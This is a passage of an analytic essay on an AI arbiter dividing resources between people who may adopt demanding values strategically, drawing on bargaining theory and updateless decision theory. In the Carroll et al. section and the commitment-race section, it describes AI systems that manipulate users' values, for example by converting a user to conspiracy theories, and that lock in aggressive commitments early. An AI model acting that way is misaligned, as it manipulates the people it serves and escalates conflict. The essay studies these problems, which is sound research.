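If the arbiter instead splits the unit evenly whatever it finds, this person expects 0.5(1 − q). The even split is better when q is below about 0.31, the same threshold as the arbiter's. Below it, a person could accept the risk of turning out to be a genuine holder to avoid a world full of converts.

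Insurance works on the same principle. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies it to the United States and China, supposing that each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and otherwise gets 1. If both care about orders of magnitude, each values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so a deal for 5,000 each is much better for both. But a side that is more than about 92 percent sure of winning will no longer accept an even split.

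Someone who genuinely holds his values is already certain of them, so he has no reason to agree to the bargain now, and nobody asked him to agree before he was certain. He can also deny that there was such a time. If he has held a belief since childhood, he may not recognise the person without it as himself, and may see no reason to honour what that person would have agreed to. Hypothetical consent still counts for something, but much less than actual consent.

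### A better deal for genuine holders

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, analyses a sale with much the same conflict. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each trader knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Myerson calls the seller at $80 and the buyer at $20 "strong" because they would accept fewer prices. If a mediator always sets the price halfway between the traders' reported values, weak traders have a reason to pose as strong. If the buyer is honest, a weak seller expects to gain $30 by being honest and $45 by lying.

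The mediator can remove this temptation by sometimes blocking the sale when a trader claims to be strong. In the plan with the highest average profit, a sale between a weak and a strong trader goes ahead five times in six, at a price that leaves the strong trader no profit. A weak trader expects $33.33 whether they lie or not, and a strong trader expects nothing. Myerson also describes a plan in which these sales go ahead only half the time but the strong trader takes the whole gain. Strong traders then expect $5 and weak ones $25, so the average falls from $16.67 to $15.

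Both traders would choose the first plan before learning their own values, but a strong trader would much prefer the second afterwards. Holmstrom and Myerson compared six definitions of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which welfare is judged and in whether incentives are taken into account. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how the time at which people commit to a procedure affects what contracts can achieve when some people know things that others don't. An AI that bargains from a prior judges welfare at the earliest stage, which is the least favourable to genuine holders.

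Myerson's method of blocking some sales suggests a gentler policy for Ana and Ben. If Ben is intransigent, the AI could give him 0.8 with probability 0.62 and otherwise give Ana the whole unit. An ordinary Ben would expect 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.496 from becoming intransigent, slightly less than the 0.5 he gets by not changing. A Ben who genuinely held the intransigent values would get his demand 62 percent of the time instead of never. Ana would expect 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 = 0.504 against him, so she loses nothing.

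By the arbiter's score, this policy beats both refusing and conceding whenever Ben might be a genuine holder. The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.31 therefore apply only to an AI that has to choose between yes and no. But the lottery only helps genuine holders who will accept one. A Ben who thinks it's sacrilege to gamble with the valley gains nothing from a 62 percent chance, so with him the AI is back to choosing between yes and no. The AI also has to know roughly what odds would lead an ordinary Ben to convert, because he does so at 0.65.

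### Models in which nobody chooses their values

Economists call each possible version of a party, with its own values and information, a type. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's theory to bargainers who are unsure of each other's type. Their solution maximises a generalised Nash product, which has a factor for every type instead of one for every party. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, writes it in a form that allows for more than two parties:

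∏ (xₜ − dₜ)^p(t)

Here xₜ is what type t can expect from the bargain, dₜ is what it gets without one, and p(t) is its prior probability. A rare type has a small exponent and so less influence. With these weights, splitting one type into two identical ones changes nothing. Treutlein adds that the weights seem fair when judged before anyone knows their type.

Applied to Ana and Ben, Harsanyi and Selten's formula never allows outright refusal. A genuine holder gains zero from an even split, and zero to any positive power is zero, so the whole product is zero even if only one Ben in a million is a genuine holder. The arbiter with the 0.31 threshold first averaged the two Bens into one party, which let an ordinary Ben's half make up for a genuine holder's zero. The formula counts them as separate claimants, so one's gain cannot offset the other's loss. This expresses the genuine holder's complaint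 mathematically, and anyone who finds that complaint convincing has a reason to prefer the formula. The lottery passes the formula's test because it leaves a genuine holder with something.

Treutlein's model is probably the closest existing one to an AI that bargains without knowing what the parties value. In it, agents in parts of the universe that can't affect each other may still cooperate, because similar agents tend to reason alike. A common prior assigns each agent a type, which covers both its values and its situation. Treutlein shows how much the gains from a compromise depend on beliefs about which other agents exist. In an example with two types whose utility is the square root of the resources spent on it, each type gains 41 percent if it thinks another agent is equally likely to be of either type. The gain drops to 5 percent if it sees only a 25 percent chance that another agent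 is of the other type. Treutlein assumes that everyone shares the same prior and warns that the analysis might fail without this assumption.

Treutlein also thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, so a threat shouldn't set the disagreement point. This doesn't help against Ben, because his disagreement point is zero before and after he converts.

*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) adds the requirement that nobody should gain by misreporting their type. Its generalisation of the Nash solution selects the plan in the later lecture that gives strong traders $5. An AI that reads values accurately needs less protection against lying. Its situation is closer to the one in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020), where the parties' private information becomes public or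 verifiable by the time they carry out the agreement. Under mild conditions, the efficient outcomes of that paper's bargaining game still belong to Myerson's solution.

All these models take types as given. In his lecture, Myerson describes a manager's talent as "a given fact" that doesn't depend on the manager's choices, and treats hidden effort, which the manager does choose, as a separate problem. Strategic value adoption combines the two, since Ben chooses to join the movement and joining changes his type. An arrangement that helps with one problem can make the other worse. In Myerson's examples, ownership gives people a reason to work hard, but it also gives them conflicting interests, which makes them less candid.

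An AI can't simply put a prior over types into one of these formulas and follow the answer, because the policy it adopts changes how many people are of each type. The probability that Ben demands 0.8 is q if the AI refuses and 1 if it concedes. The AI has to predict that probability separately for each policy before comparing the policies.

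## Can the AI ignore strategic changes of value and still learn what people want?

Suppose Ben asks the AI to spend his half of the unit on a house in the city, and two years later he wants to live by the sea. An AI that serves him should notice and change its plans. If he instead comes to think that any share below 0.8 is worthless, under the defence the AI should still give him half. Both are real changes in what Ben values, and the AI learns of both in the same way.

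The AI can't avoid the problem of strategic changes of value by never learning anything new. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns against assuming that the people a system affects, and their values, will stay the same while the system runs. People still recognise honour as a value, for example, but they practise it differently now.

### What the AI could fix in advance

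The AI could fix how much each party counts, the rule that turns values into outcomes, or the values themselves.

Fixing how much each party counts might mean always giving Ana and Ben equal weight in the Nash product. A movement then can't gain by recruiting more members. But this does nothing about the 0.8 demand, because the formula that gave Ben his 0.8 already weighted the two equally.

The defence works better if each party's weight is a share of the resource. Ana and Ben each start with half, which is the disagreement point. After converting, Ben finds his half worthless without another 0.3 from Ana's half, but she would lose by giving it to him, so she keeps it. If the AI can use lotteries, Ben can trade his half for a chance at 0.8. The Nash solution gives him 0.8 with a probability of about 0.31 and otherwise gives Ana everything. By his original values, Ben's expected share is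 worth 0.25, half of what he had before he converted. Fixed shares disadvantage people who later have a good claim to more. If Ben has an accident and needs expensive care, he still starts with half.

An AI that bargains from a prior follows a fixed rule. Some fixed rules would still reward Ben, though. For example, "maximise the Nash product of whatever values you find" gives him 0.8. A rule of refusing the demand removes his reward, but it also refuses people who genuinely hold the demand, even if they held it long before the cut-off date.

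The AI could hold the values themselves fixed by recording what everyone values on the cut-off date and applying the Nash formula to that record from then on. An ordinary Ben gets 0.5 however his values later change. A genuine holder whose record already contains the demand gets 0.8, so this is kinder to him than refusing. But the AI also ignores genuine changes after the cut-off date, so it would keep building Ben a house in the city even if he came to love the sea.

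A natural compromise is to let the record determine the size of Ben's share and his present values determine how the AI uses it. This works well when there is only one thing to divide, but with two, the size of a share is harder to separate from its use.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a lake and a forest. Ana values the lake at 0.8 and the forest at 0.2, and Ben values them at 0.5 each. The Nash solution gives Ana the lake and Ben the forest. Then Ben takes up fishing and stops caring about the forest. If the AI recalculates, it gives Ben five eighths of the lake and Ana everything else, and her result drops from 0.8 to 0.5. Ben didn't change his values to exploit anyone, since by his old values his own result drops from 0.5 to about 0.31, but Ana is still worse off.

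The AI could instead treat the existing division as the disagreement point and look only for trades that both Ana and Ben want. Ben then swaps the forest for an eighth of the lake, and Ana's result rises to 0.9. He gets much less of the lake than he would from a recalculation, but his new tastes can't leave Ana worse off. He could still adopt more demanding values to get better terms, but he could gain only part of the value the trade creates.

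### Which of a person's values should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways for an AI to serve someone whose values change. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how they score the AI's actions, and those actions can change their state of mind.

In one example, an AI can show a user conspiracy theories. He scores the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, so he scores each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his scores as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three turns, even though he would have asked it beforehand never to do so. So an AI that serves people's present values can have a reason to change them. A bargaining AI that serves present values might find it easier to persuade Ana that 0.2 is enough than to find her a larger share.

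Scoring everything by the user's initial values removes that incentive when he starts out as a sceptic. An AI that judges a converted Ben by his original values does the same. But if the user starts out as a believer, the AI tries to keep him one and draws him back if he drifts away from the theories. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. The AI encourages him to become one. He then finds he dislikes the life and scores every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted to be a poet.

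They also consider using the values the person would have developed without the AI. This allows people to grow, but the AI can't help them grow further than they would have alone. Another of their rules requires that no version of the person, past or future, ends up worse off than if the AI had done nothing. In the conspiracy example, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing.

All eight approaches either encourage unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be much use, and Carroll and colleagues suspect there is no simple solution. Their results count most heavily against an AI that lets old values decide everything. If the old values only determine the size of the poet's share, he can stop writing and use that share for something else.

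### Puppies and rainbows

An updateless AI can fail to serve people's present values even when nobody has told it to ignore them. Demski's *Geometric UDT* illustrates this with an AI that is about to fill the universe with either puppies or rainbows. Humans value only one of the two, and the AI's prior gives each an even chance. The AI will be able to tell which one they value within three seconds of being switched on. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, but a universe full of puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. A universe full of the wrong one is worth nothing.

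| Policy | Each set of values concerns only its own world | Each set of values concerns both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |

In the first case, the policy of making whatever people value scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95. This is the best policy under the prior, so the AI observes what people want and gives it to them, and learning does not conflict with being updateless.

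The second case involves values that Demski calls "nosy neighbors". A puppy-lover of this kind also wants puppies in the world where humans love rainbows. Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if people value rainbows, because it counts in both worlds, and 0 if they don't, for an average of 100. Making what people value is worth either 90 or 100, which averages 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after it has seen that people love puppies.

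Demski argues that people can care about a world that doesn't exist because the actual world can contain facts about what would have happened there. For instance, somebody might simulate it in detail. He considers giving such values zero probability but decides against it because human values may well be nosy in this way.

Moral convictions often apply even to worlds where the person doesn't hold them. Someone who thinks it's wrong to torture animals usually thinks it would still be wrong if they had grown up not minding. If Ben believes that nobody may divide the valley, he wants it left whole even in a world where he doesn't believe that. Most tastes don't work this way. Someone who likes orange juice doesn't want to be given it in a world where they hate it. An updateless AI is therefore most likely to stop responding to people's values on the moral questions where people disagree most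 strongly.

Strange possibilities in the prior can have a similar effect. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gave a 50 percent chance to living among lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is not updateless. Even after learning that it lives on Earth, the agent refuses to pay Omega, because that policy would earn it rewards in the lizard world.

Demski discusses a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent is updateless at first but sooner or later updates on everything it observes. He doesn't fully endorse it, and it would weaken the defence against Ben, who could wait for the update. Suppose Ana's representative will refuse his demand until it updates on his new values, and the deal loses 10 percent of its value each year. If the update comes after four years, Ben gets 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52, which is more than the 0.5 he could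 have had at once from an even split. A fifth year would reduce this to 0.47 and deter him, but a more patient Ben would hold out for longer.

### A bargain among hypotheses

Demski's remedy is to treat each hypothesis about human values as a party to a Nash bargain. The disagreement point is the policy that an ordinary, updating AI would follow. If Hᵢ is a hypothesis, π a policy and π_b the updating policy, the AI chooses the π that maximises

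∏ᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)]

Each bracket is the expected gain over the updating policy if that hypothesis is true. As one commenter noticed, the product of two losses is also positive, so the AI has to exclude any policy that does worse in expectation than the updating policy under at least one hypothesis.

When both sets of values are nosy, the updating policy is worth 90 if people value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. No trade can benefit both, since any policy worth more than 90 to puppy-lovers is worth less than 100 to rainbow-lovers. The AI therefore stays with the updating policy and makes puppies for people who love puppies. A trade would be possible if, for example, puppies were much easier to make in the world where people love rainbows, and rainbows were much easier to make in the world where people love puppies.

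Any policy from such a bargain is also the best one according to some prior, although usually not the one the AI started with. Demski calls the AI's actual probabilities its honest prior and the weights that would justify the bargain its fair prior. He doesn't calculate the fair prior for this case, but it has to make 90 units of puppy value count for as much as 100 units of rainbow value, which requires a weight of about 0.53 on puppies and 0.47 on rainbows. The AI gives puppies this extra weight, without believing that they are more likely, because under its honest prior it could ignore people's real values completely, even with overwhelming evidence of what they are.

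This remedy ensures that the AI learns, but it would bring back Ben's reward for converting. An updating AI gives Ben 0.8 if he has the demand. If that is his disagreement point, no bargain among the hypotheses can give him less. Demski's method could perhaps use a different disagreement point, such as what Ben would get with the values he would have held if nobody had rewarded the demand. The AI would then have to work out what those values were.

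### Is it a mistake to make only rainbows?

One commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought the AI in the second case was right. The commenter reasoned that if neither set of values depends on which world the AI is in, there is no point in finding out, and the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

Demski replied that this depends on what the even odds mean. He agreed that the AI should make rainbows if people's preferences really are half for puppies and half for rainbows. But the odds might instead describe people's uncertainty about their own true values. If those values turned out to be about puppies, filling the universe with rainbows would be a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided.

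The commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that if people are sure their values are nosy, whichever they are, then in their own judgement they lose nothing on average by having rainbows everywhere. Demski came to think the disagreement was about whether to maximise one's best estimate of expected value or to look for a guarantee in terms of one's true values. He argued that people can know that Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are.

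That is correct if the alternative is an ordinary updating AI. But compared with always making rainbows, Geometric UDT gives puppy-lovers 90 instead of 0 and nosy rainbow-lovers 100 instead of 200. It gives up some expected value to protect people against the worst outcome, which is a reasonable choice but not one everybody has to make.

The commenter's argument is weaker when the two sets of values belong to different people. A single person unsure of their own values might gamble on rainbows, because they could gain as well as lose. Ana, who knows that she loves puppies, has no reason to accept a universe of rainbows just because Ben's wishes take fewer resources to satisfy.

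Another commenter suggested the simpler fix of building the AI to serve whatever values it observes around it and ignore other worlds. The AI could then learn what people want again, but the original problem would return, because it would observe Ben's adopted values and serve them.

### Adopting the opposite of someone's values

Demski's method stalls if one hypothesis is the exact negative of another. Any gain over the disagreement point under one is an equal loss under the other, so both gains are zero under every policy the method allows. That makes the whole product zero. Suppose a change would bring gains of 10 under two other hypotheses and make no difference to the opposed pair. The product is 10 × 10 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for doing nothing, so the AI has no reason to make the change.

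Demski expects machine learning to produce a very broad set of hypotheses about what humans value, in which every set of values may have an exact negative. In that case, no change is an improvement under all of them. He suggests that the AI might look for improvements only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, large enough that it almost certainly includes what humans really value.

The same thing can happen when the Nash bargain is between people. Suppose Carl joins Ana and Ben and comes to want only that Ana has as little as possible. The AI can't give Ana anything without leaving Carl below his disagreement point, so her gain is zero. The product of everyone's gains is then zero however the AI divides the rest, and all those divisions tie. Carl gets nothing for himself, but Ben might pay someone to adopt Carl's values if he expected the AI to break the tie in Ben's favour.

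Ben gains more from milder hostility. Suppose there is no Carl, and Ben comes to resent each bit of Ana's share as much as he enjoys each bit of his own. If she gets x, his gain is (1 − x) − x, and the AI maximises x(1 − 2x). This is largest at x = 0.25, so Ben gets 0.75. Lotteries don't prevent this, because they protected Ana only while Ben didn't mind her having everything. Cederborg's proposed limit on preferences about other people would remove this advantage.

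### Changing one's mind after the cut-off date

Suppose the unit is land that Ben wanted for farming. After the cut-off date, he learns that a herd of wild horses lives there and becomes convinced that its survival matters more than his farm. The herd will die out on less than 0.8 of the land, so smaller shares are now worthless to him. Nobody offered him anything to change his mind, but he now has the same values as a Ben who joined the movement to get 0.8.

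An AI that ignores all such changes gives no extra influence to people who have learned something. A cut-off date of 1750 would have come before most of the organised movement against slavery. If the AI had fixed people's shares on that date, those who later turned against slavery could at least have used their shares to help end it. But enslaved people would probably have had no shares, because those in power gave them no say.

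With fixed shares, Ben can give his half of the land to the horses, which isn't enough. If he persuades Ana, they can give the whole unit. A new moral conviction can therefore gain influence as more people adopt it, even though nobody gets a larger share by holding it more stubbornly.

To be fairer to sincere converts, the AI could extrapolate from Ben's earlier self, estimating what he would have concluded on the cut-off date if somebody had told him about the herd and gone through the arguments with him. If he would have sided with the horses, the AI can count that view as already his. This also discourages one kind of strategic adoption, because Ben gains nothing by looking for a sound argument for the demand if the AI has taken any such argument into account from the start.

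Extrapolation helps less when no argument produced the change. People's values change when they have children, fall ill or live among strangers, and somebody who hasn't had the experience may not be able to reason their way to the new values. The extrapolated values may also depend on the order in which the simulated Ben hears the arguments. A movement that is good at persuading people might persuade him in the simulation too.

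The AI could also ask whether Ben would have changed if nobody had rewarded the change. Ben would still have cared about the horses, but the strategic adopter would not have joined the movement. This is the right distinction because it defines a genuine holder. One of Carroll and colleagues' eight approaches instead relies on what a person would have valued without the AI. If the AI was what told Ben about the horses, removing it would also remove an honest reason for his new view.

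It is hard to answer either question just by looking at how Ben's values moved. Carroll and colleagues show that the same pattern of scores and changes can describe a man falling for conspiracy theories or, in a different story, an influence that seems welcome.

Sometimes a moral argument is so new that the AI's prior didn't include it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that an agent should then revise its prior to include the new possibility and use the revised prior to reconsider its commitments. The AI would ask what policy it would have chosen if it had known that people might come to care about wild horses. It might have chosen to make an exception for them, but it would also have to consider how many other people would then start caring about horses to get the land.

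### Evidence about motives

An AI that could read minds well might look for Ben's motive directly. Otherwise it could look at evidence such as whether he changed soon after he heard about the AI's policy, or whether he had made sacrifices for the horses when he had nothing to gain.

Existing tests of whether a change of values is authentic wouldn't help much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a rubric for deciding whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values. A change doesn't count as distortion if the user thought about the chatbot's view, integrated it and feels that it authentically represents them. A successful strategic adopter would pass easily, because he has thought hard about his new values and sincerely feels that they are his own.

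The strategic motive may also belong to someone other than the person whose values change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot changed how immoral people considered certain acts and how severely they wanted to punish them. A movement could use such chatbots on people who have never heard of the bargaining AI. These converts would have no strategic motive, so the AI would have to examine the motives of whoever influenced them. Ben could also use such a chatbot on himself. Coming to find half a valley worthless is a much bigger change than judging an act a little more harshly, but he might no longer need years in a movement to change.

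However, the AI doesn't have to be especially good at judging motives. Suppose it gives an intransigent Ben 0.8 if he passes a test of sincerity and gives Ana the whole unit if he fails. If Ben adopts his new values for gain, he can expect 0.8 times his chance of passing, so he does better to keep his old values if that chance is below 0.625. A test that passes 90 percent of sincere people and 60 percent of strategic adopters would therefore deter the adopters. The lottery that gave Ben 0.8 with probability 0.62 is the same scheme with a test he is equally likely to pass whether or not he is sincere.

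This only works if people who fail the test are penalised. If Ben still gets an even split when he fails, he expects 0.5 plus 0.3 times his chance of passing. He then gains by converting, however small that chance is, unless changing his values has some downside for him. A test that deters him therefore has to leave one sincere person in ten with nothing.

Ana also loses when the AI gets better at recognising sincerity. If Ben is sincere, she expects 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 with the test and 0.504 with the lottery. Her values haven't changed, and she may not care about horses. Proof that Ben is sincere would show that he isn't exploiting the AI, but Ana could still ask why he should save the herd with her land.

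## Do parties simply adopt their values earlier?

A cut-off date removes Ben's reason to join the movement next year. But if he expects the cut-off, he has a reason to join this year, and if other people expect it too, he may want to join before they do. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described this kind of pressure in his 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem*.

### How a commitment race starts

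Kokotajlo's argument concerns consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone they think might give in and not retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In everyday life, reputation usually matters enough to stop them giving in. Even a consequentialist won't hand over their lunch money if they expect this to attract more bullies. But reputation doesn't protect them when the stakes are very high or when it counts for little.

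If two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other's best option is then to swerve. Each therefore wants to commit first, even though an agent that commits early knows less than it would if it waited. Both would benefit if they both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. If they commit without knowing that the other has done the same, neither can swerve and they crash.

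Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit while they are still immature, when they may not yet have the kind of cleverness needed to foresee the crash and choose a more careful commitment. He thinks the stakes justify much more thought, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the most likely outcome. He also expects AIs to find commitments easier than people do, since an AI can bind itself by altering its code.

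Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent conflict between AIs, gives a simple case in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they discover that the demands add up to 120 percent.

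An escape clause may not prevent incompatible demands. Each AI could demand 60 percent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand, but this would give the other a reason to demand a lot and wait for it to back down. Both may therefore leave the clause out.

In Kokotajlo's argument, being "first" depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on the clock. Each agent learns about the others in its own order and gives way to whatever commitments it already knows about. Suppose Ana binds herself on Monday and Ben on Wednesday. If Ana worked out on Sunday that Ben was going to demand 0.8 whatever she did, and lowered her own demand to fit, then Ben was first in this sense, because he didn't let her plans influence his.

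Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, because the agent fixes its response to everything it might observe. No real agent can work out all the implications of what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy, and the race pushes it to think less. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

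DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values as commitments too, so the argument also covers people who adopt values strategically.

### Getting in before the cut-off date

How much Ben gains by converting early depends on how the AI uses the date. If it applies the Nash formula to a record of everyone's values on that day, Ben can join the movement on his own the week before and get 0.8 permanently, as long as Ana keeps her values. Ana has the same opportunity, so they are back in their game of Chicken, except that they must now convert before the date.

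An AI that uses its prior to choose one policy for everyone is harder to exploit. The arbiter described earlier refuses the 0.8 demand as long as fewer than about 31 percent of people hold it genuinely. Suppose 10 percent do, and another 25 percent adopt it before the cut-off date. If the arbiter counts them all as genuine holders, it puts the share at 35 percent. Refusing then scores 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625 and conceding scores 0.16 + 0.04 × 0.35 = 0.174, so it concedes, although it would have refused at the true share of 10 percent.

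This arbiter can see people's values but not when they adopted them. Once it concedes, the remaining 65 percent have a reason to adopt the demand too, and every Ana ends up with 0.2.

The early adopters succeed only because the arbiter mistakes them for genuine holders. If it recognised them, it would judge their results by their original values and keep refusing. Ana's representative loses a deal with anyone who rejects an even split, sincere or not, but it would give in only if the movement raised the total share of such people to 60 percent.

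One person can hardly move these shares. Suppose the arbiter will settle a thousand disputes like this one, and 100 of the thousand Bens are genuine holders. The arbiter concedes once 311 Bens have the demand, so 211 others must adopt it early, and any fewer would achieve nothing. A Ben who converts on his own has almost no chance of changing the outcome. He would also do better to wait for others to convert, because he can still adopt the demand after the arbiter has started to concede.

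An organised group can overcome both problems by getting all 211 to convert together, and each of them gains overall if their loss from converting is less than 0.3. If the cut-off date is twenty years away, the group also has time for slower methods, such as raising children to believe that nobody may divide the valley.

Smaller demands need fewer recruits. If 1 percent of people genuinely demand 0.6, the arbiter concedes once about 2.4 percent of people make that demand, so 15 recruits per thousand people are enough, although each recruit gains only 0.1.

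Ana's side can organise as well. If 35 percent of people on each side have the 0.8 demand, two intransigent people will meet in about 12 percent of disputes, and no division will satisfy them both. To be ready in time, groups also have to choose their demand before they know what the AI will divide or how many of their opponents are doing the same, so some will have prepared for the wrong bargain.

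### Setting the date in the past

Announcing a cut-off date of next January gives everyone until then to adopt new values. Governments sometimes make a tax change take effect on the day they announce it, so that people have no time to act before it applies. An AI could go further and choose a date that has already passed, so that by the time anyone hears about it, it is too late to act.

The date would need to come before people could foresee the AI. Yudkowsky published his account of CEV in 2004, so few people can have adopted values before then with such an AI in mind. But people may have adopted values to get better deals from each other. Schelling was already writing in 1956 about how negotiators gain by binding themselves. If a community became inflexible in 1950 to win a land dispute with its neighbours, and would otherwise have stayed flexible, its members weren't genuine holders even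 then. The date wouldn't exclude them unless it came before they became inflexible.

The AI would also have to find out what people valued at the time. Hardly anyone has left a record of whether they would have accepted half a valley in 2003. The AI could look at letters, votes and past behaviour, but people's memories may mislead it, because a convert can sincerely remember having always felt the same way. Anyone born after the date had no values then. The AI could estimate what they would have valued if nobody had rewarded intransigence, but the result would then depend much more on that estimate than on the date.

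A past date also deters people only if, before the AI exists, they expect it to be used. Suppose Ben loses 0.1 by converting, and the AI will use the record, so converting early would gain him 0.3 if the date is still to come. He has a reason to convert if he thinks the chance of that is more than one in three. The AI's builders could promise now to use an early date, but Ben might doubt that they will keep the promise once powerful groups ask them to move the date.

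### Does an updateless agent need to race?

The AI also has to commit early. It must fix its policy before it learns which values Ben has, and its builders may be tempted to fix the policy before they have thought it through because they fear Ben will act first.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a rational agent should end up in this position. He told Soto that an updateless agent need never stay ignorant, except when somebody makes themselves worse off specifically to punish it for learning.

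Another commenter developed this argument. A commitment race requires agents who are afraid to learn what others have committed to, because knowing would make them give in. An updateless agent doesn't have to give in. If it learned that the other driver had committed to going straight, it could still go straight often enough to make the other driver wish they had cooperated.

Yudkowsky has applied the same idea to dividing $10. If he thinks $5 is fair and someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and making the demand earlier doesn't help.

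Ana's representative could treat Ben's demand for 0.8 this way by accepting it with probability 0.62, the same probability that deters an ordinary Ben in the arbiter's lottery. Against a genuine holder, Ana would expect 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.124, whereas outright refusal would give her nothing. This policy is better for her than conceding if genuine holders make up less than about 80 percent of people, while outright refusal is better than conceding only if they make up less than 60 percent.

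Soto didn't think this removed the trade-off between responding well to information and being exploited through it. The agent must decide whether its action will depend on a piece of information before learning it, and so before knowing whether the dependence will harm it. It can base this decision only on its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently. The agent can't look at everything first and then decide what to ignore, because by then the information has already influenced its decision.

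An arbiter whose prior puts the share of genuine holders at 10 percent may later find that 35 percent of people make the demand. It may have underestimated the number of genuine holders, or a movement may have been recruiting. If its policy depends on the observed share, movements can change the policy by recruiting, but if its policy ignores that share, it may refuse many genuine holders because of a bad estimate.

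By the arbiter's own score, conceding by mistake is worse than refusing by mistake. Refusing when 35 percent are genuine gives 0.1625 instead of 0.174, a loss of about 7 percent. Conceding when only 10 percent are genuine gives 0.164 instead of 0.225, a loss of about 27 percent. The arbiter should therefore probably keep refusing. If it found the demand in 70 percent of people, however, refusing might give 0.075 instead of 0.188, and ignoring what it saw would be much harder to justify.

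Some commenters doubted that updateless agents could race at all. One argued that such an agent only discovers a decision it was always going to make, so it makes no sense to ask which agent decides first. Soto replied that neither agent knows in advance what it will decide, and each may believe that its choice affects the other's, perhaps because the other is trying to predict it. An agent that expects its opponent to predict it and give way has a reason to be aggressive and to avoid thinking too hard about the opponent. Soto worries that an AI might reason like this early on, while its beliefs are still poor. He thinks almost all deliberation by such agents would probably be safe, however.

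Greater intelligence may not help as much as one would expect. Soto compares the problem to Go, where players who improve find it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of themselves. Cleverer bargainers find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get slightly more than their share. Dai, who has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009, isn't sure a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem that he doesn't know how to solve.

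### When the prior leaves something out

The pressure to commit early also makes the AI's prior more likely to lack something important. Macé and colleagues use a game of Chicken to examine what an updateless agent should do about this.

Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who moves first and can perfectly predict her response. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0, her best result. If her policy is to swerve whenever he dares, he dares and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. The opponent moves first in time, but Alice's policy comes first in Kokotajlo's sense, because the opponent responds to it.

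Some opponents might dare no matter what Alice's policy is. Let p be the probability of meeting one. If Alice always dares, her expected payoff is −10p, because she crashes into these opponents and everyone else swerves. If she swerves whenever her opponent dares, her payoff is −1, because every opponent then dares. She should therefore swerve if p is greater than 1/10. The opponents who always dare are like parties who genuinely hold their values, and 1/10 is like the arbiter's threshold of 0.31.

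In a harder version, it has never occurred to Alice that such opponents exist. She plans to dare, and then sees her opponent dare, which she had thought impossible. If she is "closed-minded", she ignores what she has just realised and drives straight on. If she is "open-minded", she reconsiders her policy using the prior she should have had at the start. If she decides she should have considered the two kinds of opponent equally likely, always daring was worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

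An ordinary opponent can exploit Alice's awareness growth. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of opponents who always dare and swerve in case he is one, so he dares. She gets −1, when she could have got 0 against him by refusing to reconsider.

No rule can always avoid exploitation and still be optimal by the revised prior. Swerving is optimal by that prior, but an ordinary opponent can exploit it. Always daring is the only policy he can't exploit, and it is worth just −5 by the revised prior. Macé and colleagues define one version of open-minded updatelessness that is always optimal by the revised prior and another that is never exploitable. They prefer the optimal version because they think the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

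An open-minded arbiter would have the same weakness. Suppose its designers never imagined that anyone could find a share below 0.8 worthless, so its policy is to split everything evenly. Then it meets a Ben who does. If it decides its prior should have given such people a probability of one half, it concedes, because one half is above 0.31. An ordinary Ben who knew how the arbiter revises its prior would have had a reason to become the first such person it met.

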